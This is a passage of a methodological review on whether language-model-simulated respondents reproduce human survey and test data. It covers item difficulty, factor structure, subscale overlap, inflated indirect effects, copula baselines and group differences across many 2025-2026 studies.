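Factor analysis could have made the same answers look much better. If every simulated respondent answered one category too high on every question, the correlations would stay the same, and an invariance test would attribute the shift to the latent variable. Answers that are too predictable would show up only in a test of strict invariance. Multigroup software for ordered categories often needs both samples to use the same set of answers, so researchers merge categories, and an unused answer may disappear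 before the analysis begins.

Models can also answer individual questions inaccurately even when they match the overall response pattern. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* reports that models captured people's overall response patterns but made larger errors on negatively worded questions, which is consistent with the tendency to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

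The Rasch model does not replace factor analysis, though. It assumes that the items measure one dimension and are all equally related to it, so a researcher who applies it to engagement and job satisfaction separately would not notice that the two had merged in the simulated sample. A test of equal intercepts would probably also have found the malware items, since they differ from the other items and not just from the human average.

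### Do models find the same questions difficult?

Knowledge tests have an advantage over self-reports here because researchers can compare how often simulated examinees and real people get each item wrong. Test developers would like to know an item's difficulty before a pilot, which is expensive and may leak new questions. Simulated examinees' answers give good estimates of difficulty only if the examinees vary in ability roughly as people do and make mistakes on the questions that people find hard.

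Early models varied less in ability than students did. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had six models answer 20 college algebra questions 150 times each, without profiles, and scored the answers on a scale fixed from students' answers. The standard deviation of ability was 0.98 logits among students and between 0.29 and 0.58 for the models. GPT-3.5 still got the order of the questions mostly right, with difficulty estimates that correlated at .83 with the students', but these were typically off by 1.9 logits. Estimates from only 50 students correlated at .92 and were typically off by 0.55 logits, although this overstates their accuracy because the same students were also part of the benchmark.

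On other tests, even the order was often wrong. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in reading, history and economics. Larger models put nearly all the probability on one answer, so the researchers adjusted the temperature to match the distribution of people's answers as closely as possible. On one set of English reading questions, the correlation between the adjusted probability of the right answer and the share of people who chose it ranged from .32 to .56. Correlations were usually lower on the other sets. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, several models were more confident when the question was harder for the children.

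Another problem is that stronger models rarely make mistakes. If nearly every examinee gets two questions right, we cannot tell from the results which is harder. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 models as a class of examinees. On a medical licensing exam, 70 per cent of the questions in the hardest third for people were each solved by over 90 per cent of the models. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and for people was .13 on this exam. The highest correlation, .39, was on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

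One remedy is to tell the model to answer as a weaker student, but in the study by Li and colleagues this typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had much more success with 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils. They simulated classrooms with a realistic mix of four official proficiency levels, and the simulated share of right answers correlated with the real share at up to .75 for grade 4, .76 for grade 8 and .82 for grade 12. One likely reason for the better result is that their prompts drew on the assessment's descriptions of each level, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what a weak student can do.

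Acquaye and colleagues also found that models that were weaker at mathematics, mainly from Google's Gemma family, gave better predictions than stronger ones. They suggest that strong models struggle to make realistic errors. But mathematical ability cannot fully explain the differences between models. A small Llama model solved 81 per cent of the questions, about as many as the largest Gemma model, but its correlations were only .42 to .44. A small Qwen model solved more questions than the Llama model, 93 per cent, and still had higher correlations, .58 to .62.

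The correlation can also be high when the overall level is far off, and the reverse is possible too. In *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, a study from the examination provider LanguageCert, the most detailed prompts produced an average share of right answers within .02 of the real one, but a few questions were still far off.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the most specific profiles so far in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. They broke a 15-question test on subtracting fractions into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which skills each simulated student had mastered. Without such profiles, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on answered like a uniformly strong class, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 1 for the real students.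 The question difficulties estimated from its answers had a rank correlation of .24 with the real difficulties and a typical error of 6.3 logits. With profiles that made every combination of skills equally likely, the correlation rose to .86 and the error fell to 1.3 logits. With the combinations in realistic proportions, the correlation was .90 and the error 0.9 logits.

These gains depend on knowledge that a developer may not have. Zhou and colleagues estimated the realistic proportions from the same 536 students whose results the simulation was meant to reproduce, although the version with equal proportions did not need those students' data. Someone also has to know which skills the questions require, and describing a student as unable to borrow from a whole number nearly specifies which questions that student gets wrong. The method also made results worse for the smaller of two Qwen models,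 whose rank correlation fell from .54 to .42 with equal proportions and to .48 with realistic ones.

A developer who only wants to rank questions by difficulty can also ask a model to judge them. These judgments have their own bias. Zhou and colleagues note that the ten models in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national secondary school exam. A model that compares questions in pairs doesn't have to get the overall level right. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested both approaches on two American medical licensing exams. Predictions based on simple features of the questions, such as their length, had rank correlations of .23 and .10 with the real difficulties. Adding signals from simulated examinees raised these to .38 and .40,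 and adding pairwise judgments instead raised them to .43 and .45. Using both gave .45 and .48, but the gain over the judgments alone was within sampling error. A single direct rating from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did about as well, at .44 and .49. Predictions with correlations of this size could help a developer decide which questions to pilot first, but they leave most of the variation in difficulty unexplained, so the developer still needs real examinees to set the final values.

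## Do simulated scores relate to one another and to other measures as human scores do?

Researchers who survey engagement usually want to know more than its average level, such as whether engaged employees perform better or whether a reorganisation lowers engagement by worsening employees' attitudes. These relations make up the nomological network, so they are the main evidence on what a score measures. Simulated data mostly reproduce the direction of these relations but often get their strength wrong, usually by overstating it. Simulated responses also distinguish less clearly between constructs that human respondents keep separate.

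### An audit of 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the most detailed test so far. Their human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who filled in four questionnaires in March and April 2020, during the country's first lockdown. The questionnaires have 68 items: 18 on attitudes toward change at work, 17 on work engagement, 18 on the employees' own view of their performance and 15 on engagement with the changes. Each questionnaire has three subscales, for a total of 12. The work engagement subscales, for example, are vigour, dedication and absorption.

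The researchers drew 100 of these employees, keeping the proportions of men and women and of managers and other staff, and had 37 models answer as each of them. The models came out between late 2024 and mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The main profile gave an employee's gender, age, education, role, time in the organisation and in the job, sector and size of organisation. It also contained two ratings by the employee, of how much change the organisation was going through and how relevant it was to them personally. Each model answered all 68 items in one prompt, in Lithuanian, with reasoning set to a minimum. (In further runs, the researchers swapped single profile details and translated the questionnaires into English.)

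Memorisation of the questionnaires probably does not explain the results. When the researchers asked for the Lithuanian wording of an item, the best model reproduced it nearly word for word 4.7 per cent of the time, and 22 models never did. The models may still have been trained on the English originals or papers about them.

### One score and several yardsticks

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compare each simulated sample with all 263 employees in five ways and combine the results into one score between 0 and 1:

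score = 0.25 × D + 0.25 × C + 0.20 × R + 0.20 × M + 0.10 × G

D measures how closely the distributions of answers to single items agree. C is the correlation between the 2,278 item-pair correlations in the simulated sample and the same correlations in people. R is 1 minus the difference between the simulated and human samples in Cronbach's alpha on the attitude questionnaire. M compares the simulated indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement with the effect in people, which is .16. M is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the simulated effect is off by .5 or more. G measures whether differences between groups, such as managers and other staff, have the same direction and size as in people.

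| | Score | D: answers | C: correlations | R: alpha | M: indirect effect | G: group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 employees | .89 | 1.00 | .92 | .99 | .71 | .67 |
| 53 employees compared with the rest | .83 | .98 | .76 | .99 | .72 | .48 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees | .82 | .99 | .81 | .97 | .72 | .38 |
| MiniMax-M3 (best model) | .81 | .71 | .76 | .97 | 1.00 | .52 |
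| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (worst model) | .59 | .75 | .67 | .96 | .00 | .41 |

The first two rows give a high and a low estimate of the human ceiling. The 100 employees score a little too high because they are among the 263 people they are compared with. The 53 held-out employees don't have this overlap, but the large sampling error in such a small group lowers their score. A fresh sample of 100 employees would probably score between the two. The best model comes close to that range, but the median model, at .71, does not.

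The Gaussian copula in the third row is a statistical method that doesn't use a language model. For each invented respondent, a computer draws 68 normally distributed numbers, one per item, correlated in the way people's answers are. It then converts each number into an answer according to its percentile. Suppose the number for one item is −0.5, which is higher than 31 per cent of draws. If 15 per cent of people answered 1 and another 25 per cent answered 2, the 31st percentile falls among the 2s, so the invented respondent answers 2. A sample made this way has about the same share of each answer as the human sample, and about the same correlation between any two items. The method uses neither the wording of the questions nor the profiles.

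When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted the copula to the 163 employees outside the group of 100, it matched the best model and beat the other 36. They conclude that most of the models' agreement with human data can be reproduced from the correlations between items alone, without any understanding of Lithuanian employees. When they fitted the copula to all 263 employees, it scored .94, well above the score for the 100 real people, so a high score does not guarantee that simulated respondents resemble real individuals.

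The models matched the copula without any human answers, whereas the copula needed 163 people's answers to the same questionnaires. Those people also make up 62 per cent of the sample against which the researchers scored it. A copula can't be fitted to a questionnaire that nobody has filled in yet, so a model that did equally well there would be useful. But a researcher who already has 163 completed questionnaires has little reason, on this evidence, to add simulated ones.

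The copula did clearly better in a second study, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The study measures how far each real respondent's whole set of answers is from the nearest generated set, relative to the distances between real respondents. The copula's ratio was 1.04 on the first survey and 1.09 on the second. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini Flash-Lite, had ratios between 1.22 and 1.37, so they left more kinds of people without a close match.

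The ranking of models in the Lithuanian audit depends heavily on M. MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, leads because its indirect effect is almost exactly the human one. The 100 real employees score only .71 on M because an indirect effect is uncertain in a sample of that size, and a perfect simulation of them would also score .71. If MiniMax-M3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored .71 on M, their overall scores would be .76 and .73, and the gap between the best and worst model would almost disappear.

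Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried other weights for the single score. When they counted only correlations and reliability, the best model and the copula again tied, at .89, but the new ranking of the models correlated only .50 with the old one. When they gave more weight to indirect effects and group differences, the best model scored .80 and the copula .70. The single score is therefore a poor guide to which model to use, and the scores on the separate properties are more informative.

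The researchers also trained classifiers to tell simulated respondents from real ones. Given one of each, the classifiers picked out the simulated one 99 per cent of the time for the median model and 97 per cent for the model hardest to detect. They did no better than chance with respondents generated by the copula.

### Subscales that merge

One reason simulated respondents stand out may be that they answer different subscales too much alike. To measure this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use the heterotrait-monotrait ratio:

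HTMT = average correlation between items of two different subscales / √(average correlation within the first × average correlation within the second)

In the earlier example of engagement and job satisfaction, items correlated .49 within each subscale and .25 between subscales, so the ratio of between-subscale to within-subscale correlation is about .5. The ratio would be 1 if all items followed a single good-to-bad dimension equally. By convention, two subscales with a ratio above .85 are not distinct enough.

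The four questionnaires contain 12 pairs of subscales. Among the 263 employees, four pairs (33 per cent) have a ratio above .85, so even people do not separate all the subscales well. The models average 67 per cent of pairs above .85, counting only pairs for which the ratio exists. Mistral Large 3 exceeds .85 on 11 of the 12. Only Qwen 3.5 397B matches the human figure of four, and it ranks sixth on the overall score.

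Subscales overlap more in simulated data than in human data, but they remain partly distinct. In every model's data, items correlate most within a subscale, less across subscales of the same questionnaire and least across questionnaires, as they do in human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the variance that items share into a general factor, which affects every item of a questionnaire, and a specific factor for each subscale. In the performance questionnaire, the general factor accounts for 45 per cent of the shared variance among people and 58 per cent in the average model. For attitudes toward change, the figures are 67 and 76 per cent. These differences show a moderate shift toward the good-to-bad dimension that would explain many of the faults in simulated data.

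Simulated respondents also vary their answers less from item to item. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averages 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. People choose an endpoint of the scale for 27 per cent of items, while models do so for about 5 per cent and pick the midpoint far more often.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the models' high reliability to this narrow range of answers. Alpha was higher for the models than for humans in 79 per cent of the combinations of model and subscale. A narrow range cannot be the whole explanation, because moving every answer halfway toward the item's average would leave the correlations between items, and therefore alpha, unchanged. The models must also have lost more of the individual quirks, such as being vigorous but not absorbed, than of the general differences between enthusiastic and unenthusiastic employees.

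A tendency to agree with everything spoiled the answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but it has only a small effect here. In repeated runs with 31 of the models, raw answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively for every model, as they should. The average model agreed more readily than people did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Does the factor structure beat shuffled items?

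Subscales that merge also make it hard to judge whether a factor structure matches. Tucker's congruence compares two sets of loadings, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Suppose four items have loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 in people and .5, .6, .7 and .8 in a simulated sample. The order of the items is reversed, but φ is still .94, at the top of the range that psychometricians usually call fair similarity. When all loadings are positive and of middling size, φ will be high for almost any two sets. The researchers also matched each simulated factor to its closest human counterpart before comparing them, which raises φ further.

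Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore compared each model with 500 shuffled versions of itself. For each version, they reassigned the model's loadings to items at random and recalculated φ. If φ for the real arrangement is not higher than for at least 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the loadings provide no clear evidence that the model connects the right items with the right factors.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat shuffling |
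|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |

On work engagement, ten models did no better than chance, although one of them, Nemotron 3 Super, had a φ of .86, which would have passed by the usual standards. Work performance gave the strongest result, even though its average φ was lower than engagement's. The seven models that fell short on work performance had no usable factor solution, and every other model passed.

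The difference probably has as much to do with the questionnaires as with the models. The performance questionnaire covers both doing the job well and counterproductive behaviour, so its factors are distinct and shuffling destroys the pattern. In human data, the other three have a very strong general factor, so their loadings contain little pattern for a model to match. Even a sample of 100 real employees might not match it much better than the shuffled version does. If a model fails the test on these questionnaires, we therefore can't tell whether its structure is right or wrong.

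Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to add a test of measurement invariance based on changes in CFI, but dropped it because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales with so few respondents. Their results therefore do not show whether simulated and real employees' answers have equal loadings or intercepts.

### Indirect effects that are too strong

The original Lithuanian study tested the theory that employees with better attitudes toward change are more engaged, and that engaged employees perform better. Among human respondents, engagement rises by .42 standard deviations for each standard deviation of attitudes. Performance rises by .39 standard deviations for each standard deviation of engagement among employees with the same attitudes. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement is therefore .42 × .39 = .16. Attitudes also have a direct effect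 of .21 on performance.

Of the 37 models, 36 produce a positive indirect effect, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample in which all desirable traits correlate positively would also yield positive links at every step. (Milano and Marocco guard against this in tests of their own simulator by letting all five personality traits predict an outcome at once.) The size of the effect is more informative. The median across models is .42, and five models have effects between .69 and 1.19, four to seven times the human effect.

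An effect above 1 suggests a problem with the estimates. The first link in the chain is a correlation and cannot exceed 1, so the second must be above 1. That can happen when simulated attitudes and engagement are so closely correlated that a regression can hardly separate their effects, which makes its estimates extreme. In these models, the merging seen between subscales probably extends to whole questionnaires.

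The human data show no clear indirect effect for seven chains of this kind. One runs from employees' beliefs about change through their feelings about it to how well they do their tasks. When the researchers pooled the answers from all the models, four of the seven indirect effects were above .10 in size and statistically significant. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call these effects fabricated.

The simulated effects may be exaggerated rather than invented. In all seven chains, the pooled effect has the same sign as the human estimate. For the chain from beliefs to task performance, it is .23 in the simulated data and .05 in people, and a true effect of .05 is easy to miss with only 263 employees. Pooling 3,673 simulated respondents also makes small effects significant, and mixing models that answer at different levels can itself create correlations. When the models are taken one at a time,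 the median model has two such effects out of seven, and the worst, GPT-5.4-mini, has six. Whether the effects are invented or inflated, links too weak to detect in people will look like discoveries to anyone who uses simulated data to search for causal chains.

### Predicting real employees' performance

A model with realistic relations between constructs should also teach us something about real people. To check this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to each simulated sample that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement. They then used it to predict the performance scores of real employees from those employees' own attitudes and engagement. Accuracy is measured by:

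R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average for everyone)

A regression fitted to 70 per cent of the employees reached an R² of .28 on the remaining 30 per cent. Regressions fitted to simulated data had an average R² of −.14, which is worse than predicting the mean every time. R² was negative for 20 of the 37 models. Simulated data from four models did as well as the human data: Qwen 3.7 Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M3, which has the highest overall score, had an R² of −.24.

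R² can be negative even when the relations between the constructs are right. Suppose a simulated sample has exactly the right relations, but its performance scores are all too low, so that every prediction is off by .65 of a standard deviation. R² then falls by .65² = .42, from .28 to −.14. The models' answers are about half a point lower than people's on average, so part of the failure may come from such shifts. A researcher could separate shifted averages from wrong relations by correcting the average with a small human sample and then testing the regression again.

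### Why the relations come out too strong

Two main explanations remain after the audit. All 68 items were in the same prompt, so a model could have adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest this, and also that models may tend to reduce a detailed profile to one general description, such as "hardworking", and answer every item to match it. They did not compute the structural results for questionnaires split over several prompts.

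In political surveys, simulated answers can be too strongly correlated even when each item is asked in a separate prompt. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. Two open models, Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4, answered one item at a time. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were still 1.6 to 3.2 times as strongly correlated as people's. The same ratio between two human samples was 0.98 to 1.08.

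The ratio was highest, at 4.6, for GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models. Answering all the items in one prompt may have raised its ratio, but using a newer and stronger model did not remove the problem.

If a model relies heavily on one suggestive detail in a profile, its answers can become strongly correlated with one another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė illustrate this with the item "I don't like changes", which 31 models answered 20 times for each of 30 employees. Among all 263 employees, agreement with this item correlated only −.14 with how personally relevant they found the changes in their organisation. In the simulated answers, the average correlation was −.72, and for Gemini 3 Flash it was −.94. One woman in the group rated the relevance of the changes 9 out of 10 and answered the item with a 4, higher than anyone else. Gemini 3 Flash gave her a 2 in 19 of its 20 runs.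 Across the models, simulated answers to this item correlated .05 on average with the employees' own answers.

Relations between simulated scores can also become too strong because the simulated answers lack much of the variation found among real people with similar profiles. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 profiles from participants in the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. Real people with similar profiles differed a great deal, but when the researchers asked a model the same thing repeatedly, its answers varied only 12 per cent as much.

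A model that leaves out most of the differences among people with the same profile can inflate correlations between attitudes, even if it doesn't exaggerate any stereotype. As an invented example, suppose a profile explains 20 per cent of the variance in each of two attitudes, through the same details, and the attitudes are otherwise unrelated. They then correlate .20 in people. If a model reproduces the profile's influence perfectly but keeps only 12 per cent of the remaining variance, the correlation becomes .20 / (.20 + .12 × .80) = .68. In practice the models left out these differences and also exaggerated stereotypes, because the profiles produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the simulated answers as in people's.

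The 15 simulated attitudes were therefore much less independent of each other than the human ones. Suchecki and Florès measure this by the effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if no two answers were correlated and 1 if all moved together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. If they calculated it from correlations, as is common, these values imply a typical correlation between two questions of about .20 in people and .37 in the simulated data.

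Adding independent noise to every answer increases variation and lowers the correlations, but it also makes respondents inconsistent. Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, told the model that real people hold mixed views, or added a life story to the profile. With Qwen, agreement between two answers by the same simulated respondent to the same question was then only 33 to 59 per cent of the agreement between real people's answers given ten days apart. Real respondents moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8 per cent of cases, and simulated ones in 15 to 18 per cent. When the researchers forced consistent answers, the high correlations returned. Random draws cannot supply the stable differences between people that the simulated samples lack.

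Averaging, by contrast, makes the relations even stronger. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all their models' answers for each employee, the averaged answers scored .56, lower than any individual model. The indirect effect in the averaged answers was off by at least .5.

### Relations between personality traits

Relations between simulated scores are not always too strong. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, compared 111 Italian students with two samples of 150 simulated students from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The questionnaire had two items for each of the Big Five traits. In one simulated sample, the model simply answered as an Italian university student. In the other, each simulated student had a randomly drawn age, gender, field of study, housing situation and work status.

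Without individual profiles, most correlations between traits were close to zero, as one would expect when simulated respondents differ only through random word sampling. The exception was an inflated correlation between conscientiousness and agreeableness. With profiles, the correlations were larger, but several had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism. In the students' own answers, neuroticism correlated negatively with extraversion and openness.

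Carpi and De Vincenzo summarise the match by correlating the simulated trait correlations with the human ones, much like component C in the Lithuanian audit. The result was .37 without profiles and .08 with them. But five traits have only ten correlations between them, and with so few, even .37 is compatible with anything from a weak negative match to a strong positive one. The study therefore does not show that profiles made the relations worse.

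These values also look worse than the .74 that the median model reached in the Lithuanian audit, partly because the audit compared single items. Many of its 2,278 item pairs come from the same subscale, and a model can get those right just by recognising that two statements are about the same thing, which is easier than getting the relations between different traits right.

The two studies may still be consistent. If a profile includes a political party or a view of the changes at work, that detail bears on many questions at once and leads models to connect the answers too closely. Housing and field of study are poor guides to whether an extravert will also be calm, so nothing in the profile makes the model's answers correlate as human answers do. However, GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the human sample is small. A current model with richer profiles might do better on the same ten items.

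### Simple baselines and outside measures

Predicting how particular people will answer is a stricter test than matching correlations, and here too a simple method that uses human data did at least as well as the models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Their baseline predicted that each person would give the most common answer among other people with the same demographic details. On the American questions, the baseline was right 59 per cent of the time, and so was the best model. On the World Values Survey questions, which covered 63 countries, the baseline was right 39 per cent of the time and the models between 17 and 28 per cent.

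Counting correct answers favours the lookup. If 60 per cent of a group say yes, always guessing yes is right 60 per cent of the time. A simulation that says yes for a random 60 per cent of them is more lifelike but is right only 52 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues also had the models state a probability for each answer, which removes the models' disadvantage, and the lookup still did slightly better. The models again tied answers too closely to the profile. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers.

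The same fault matters for theories that rest on correlations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that researchers such as Hofstede and Schwartz derived their dimensions of cultural values from correlations between survey answers, and that the models it tests do not reproduce those correlations. A simulated sample could match the distribution of a country's answers to every question and still be useless for studying its values in this way.

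Nearly all of this evidence is about how one set of ratings relates to another. Even performance in the Lithuanian audit is the employees' own rating of their work, not a supervisor's rating or a sales figure.

When researchers measure both how models rate themselves and what they do, the two often don't match. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a simulation by Zakazov and colleagues of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner electric shocks. Models told to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models without a personality profile, and many stopped before the learner showed any distress. The least agreeable models were still obeying at that point. Psychologists usually count compliance as part of agreeableness, so one would expect the more agreeable models to obey for longer. The models may have taken "agreeable"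 to mean kind, which fits the ordinary sense of the word but makes the trait relate to other measures differently than it does in people.

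## Do differences between simulated groups match those between real groups?

Suppose a simulated survey finds that women are more engaged at work than men. Three comparisons help show whether to believe it. Testing invariance between real and simulated respondents shows whether the items work the same way in both samples. Testing invariance between simulated women and simulated men shows whether the simulated gap comes from engagement or from the way individual items work. Comparing the simulated gap with the gap between real women and men shows whether it is the right size. A simulated sample can pass one check and fail another. For example, the items may work identically in all four groups even if real women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than real men and simulated women score the same as simulated men.

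### Simulated men and simulated women

Cipriani and colleagues split each of their four simulated samples by gender and ran the usual invariance tests on the two halves. The table gives the CFI at each level:

| Level | Study 1: climate change | Study 2: information technology | Study 3: shame and guilt | Study 4: AI anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | .827 | .954 | .993 | .972 |
| Metric | about .82 | .953 | .995 | .970 |
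| Scalar | .640 | .932 | .994 | .967 |
| Strict | .554 | .931 | .996 | .965 |

In their abstract, the researchers report "full internal measurement invariance across gender", but by Chen's limits this holds only for Studies 3 and 4. In Study 2, CFI falls by .021 at the scalar level, which is twice the limit, but the researchers still treat the study as passing. In Study 1, the intercepts clearly differ between men and women, and the factor model already fitted badly. The researchers call a CFI of .827 poor when they test the whole simulated sample but acceptable when they test men against women.

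The near-perfect result in Study 3 could be a warning that the model's answers do not depend on gender. If they do not, dividing the simulated respondents into men and women is like dividing them at random, and the loadings, intercepts, residual variances and average scores will be equal apart from chance. Study 3 fits this pattern, since all the equality constraints together raise chi-square by about 16 for 21 degrees of freedom, and a random split would be expected to raise it by about 21.

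The same result could come from a model that uses gender properly, by giving one gender a higher overall level of shame without favouring any single item. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the difference between the simulated men's and women's latent averages, and the results of the same tests on real men and women. Cipriani and colleagues tested gender invariance only in the simulated samples.

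The failure in Study 2 at least suggests that the model used the gender field, since the profiles otherwise contained only age. The effect may still be small, because the simulated answers had little residual variance, which makes an intercept gap of a tenth of a point much easier to detect.

### Items that work differently for men and women

Differential item functioning, which the malware items showed between people and a model, can also occur between men and women. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) lists several ways to detect it. One of the oldest, the Mantel-Haenszel test, compares respondents with the same total score. Suppose that among people with the same total on a depression scale, 40 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men report crying spells. The women's odds are .40/.60 and the men's are .20/.80, so the odds ratio is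 about 2.7. The test combines these ratios across all total scores, and a combined ratio far from 1 means the item works differently for the two groups.

In *Gender- and age-bias in CES-D when measuring depression in China*, Zhu and Chiu analysed a widely used depression scale with data from 34,762 people aged 10 to 99. Only the item about crying worked differently for men and women, while six items worked differently by age. A faithful simulation of this population should therefore reproduce the gender difference and fail an invariance test between men and women on the crying item.

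*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, used the same scale with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. The gender differences in the simulated answers followed a different pattern from those in the human answers. Follow-up analyses suggested that sampling variance explained the differences better than the wording of the items did. This is plausible because testing 20 items with four models makes 80 comparisons, and about four of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Generating a new set of simulated answers would be an easy way to check, since an effect of the wording should appear on the same items again.

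### Changing one line of the profile

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a field is to change it and leave the rest of the profile alone. In their audit of 37 models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this with the role, education and gender of 100 Lithuanian employees. They then measured how far the scores on the 12 subscales moved. The first three columns of figures are in standard deviations of the real employees' scores:

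| Field changed | Average shift in simulated scores | Range across models | Average gap between real employees | Shift divided by its own spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (manager or not) | 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| Education (university or secondary) | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Role and education moved the scores more than gender did in every model, and both shifts almost always had the same direction as the human gap. The human gap for role was significant on seven of the 12 subscales after a correction for multiple tests, but the human gap for education rests on only 15 people with secondary education. The margin of error for education on a single subscale is therefore about half a standard deviation, which is too wide to tell whether 0.33 is too small.

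For gender, the real employees show no significant difference on any subscale. The 0.11 in the table is an average of absolute values, so chance differences don't cancel out, and a sample of about 200 women and 63 men would produce roughly that figure even if there were no gap. The simulated effect of gender therefore has no support in the human data, but it is small. Most of these models would come close to passing an invariance test between men and women trivially, because their simulated men and women answer almost alike. That similarity may be accurate for this questionnaire and population.

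The last column can give a very different impression of the same experiment. It shows the paired effect size:

paired effect size = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

Suppose changing the gender lowers the simulated scores by 0.05 points on average, and the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05. The paired effect size is then 1, which researchers would normally call large. But if real people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the shift is only a tenth of that. The paired effect size is large because every simulated respondent reacts in nearly the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest paired effect size for gender, 0.40, with a shift of 0.10 human standard deviations. Ranking models by paired effect size can also reverse their order by size of shift. For role, the paired effect size is 1.78 for GPT-5.5 and 1.66 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although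 Gemini's scores moved almost twice as far (0.98 against 0.50).

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the models do not exaggerate the role and education gaps on average. But the simulated shift comes from changing a single field, while the human gap includes everything else that distinguishes managers from their colleagues. If half of the managers' advantage came from longer service and more education, role would account for 0.23 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.49 would be about twice the right size. Comparing the shift with the human gap among employees of similar age, education and tenure would settle whether the models exaggerate the effect of role.

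### Flattened groups and exaggerated groups

Two other studies from 2026 disagree with the audit, and with each other, about the size of group gaps. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models make groups look too similar. They tested 11 open-weight models on an American survey about economic inequality and another about national identity. Each prompt contained a real respondent's 15-field profile and eight of their answers to other questions. For pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five percentage points, the median simulated gap was about a fifth of the human one on both surveys. A regression with the same inputs, trained on other people's answers, recovered 74 per cent of the gap on one survey and 55 per cent on the other.

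The models reproduced differences between groups much better for people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than for their attitudes. On the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76 per cent of the gaps in circumstances and 22 per cent of those in attitudes. Some gaps were also reversed. Real Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven of the 11 models the simulated atheists were more likely to say so.

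Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the profile swap, in which they kept each respondent's own eight answers in the prompt but attached the full profile of someone else, chosen at random. Among real people, those earning $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when they grouped them by the respondents' real incomes. The model had hardly used what the earlier answers implied about a person's wealth. Researchers often validate a simulated sample by checking that it reproduces known group differences, and a model can pass much of that check using only the labels in the profile.

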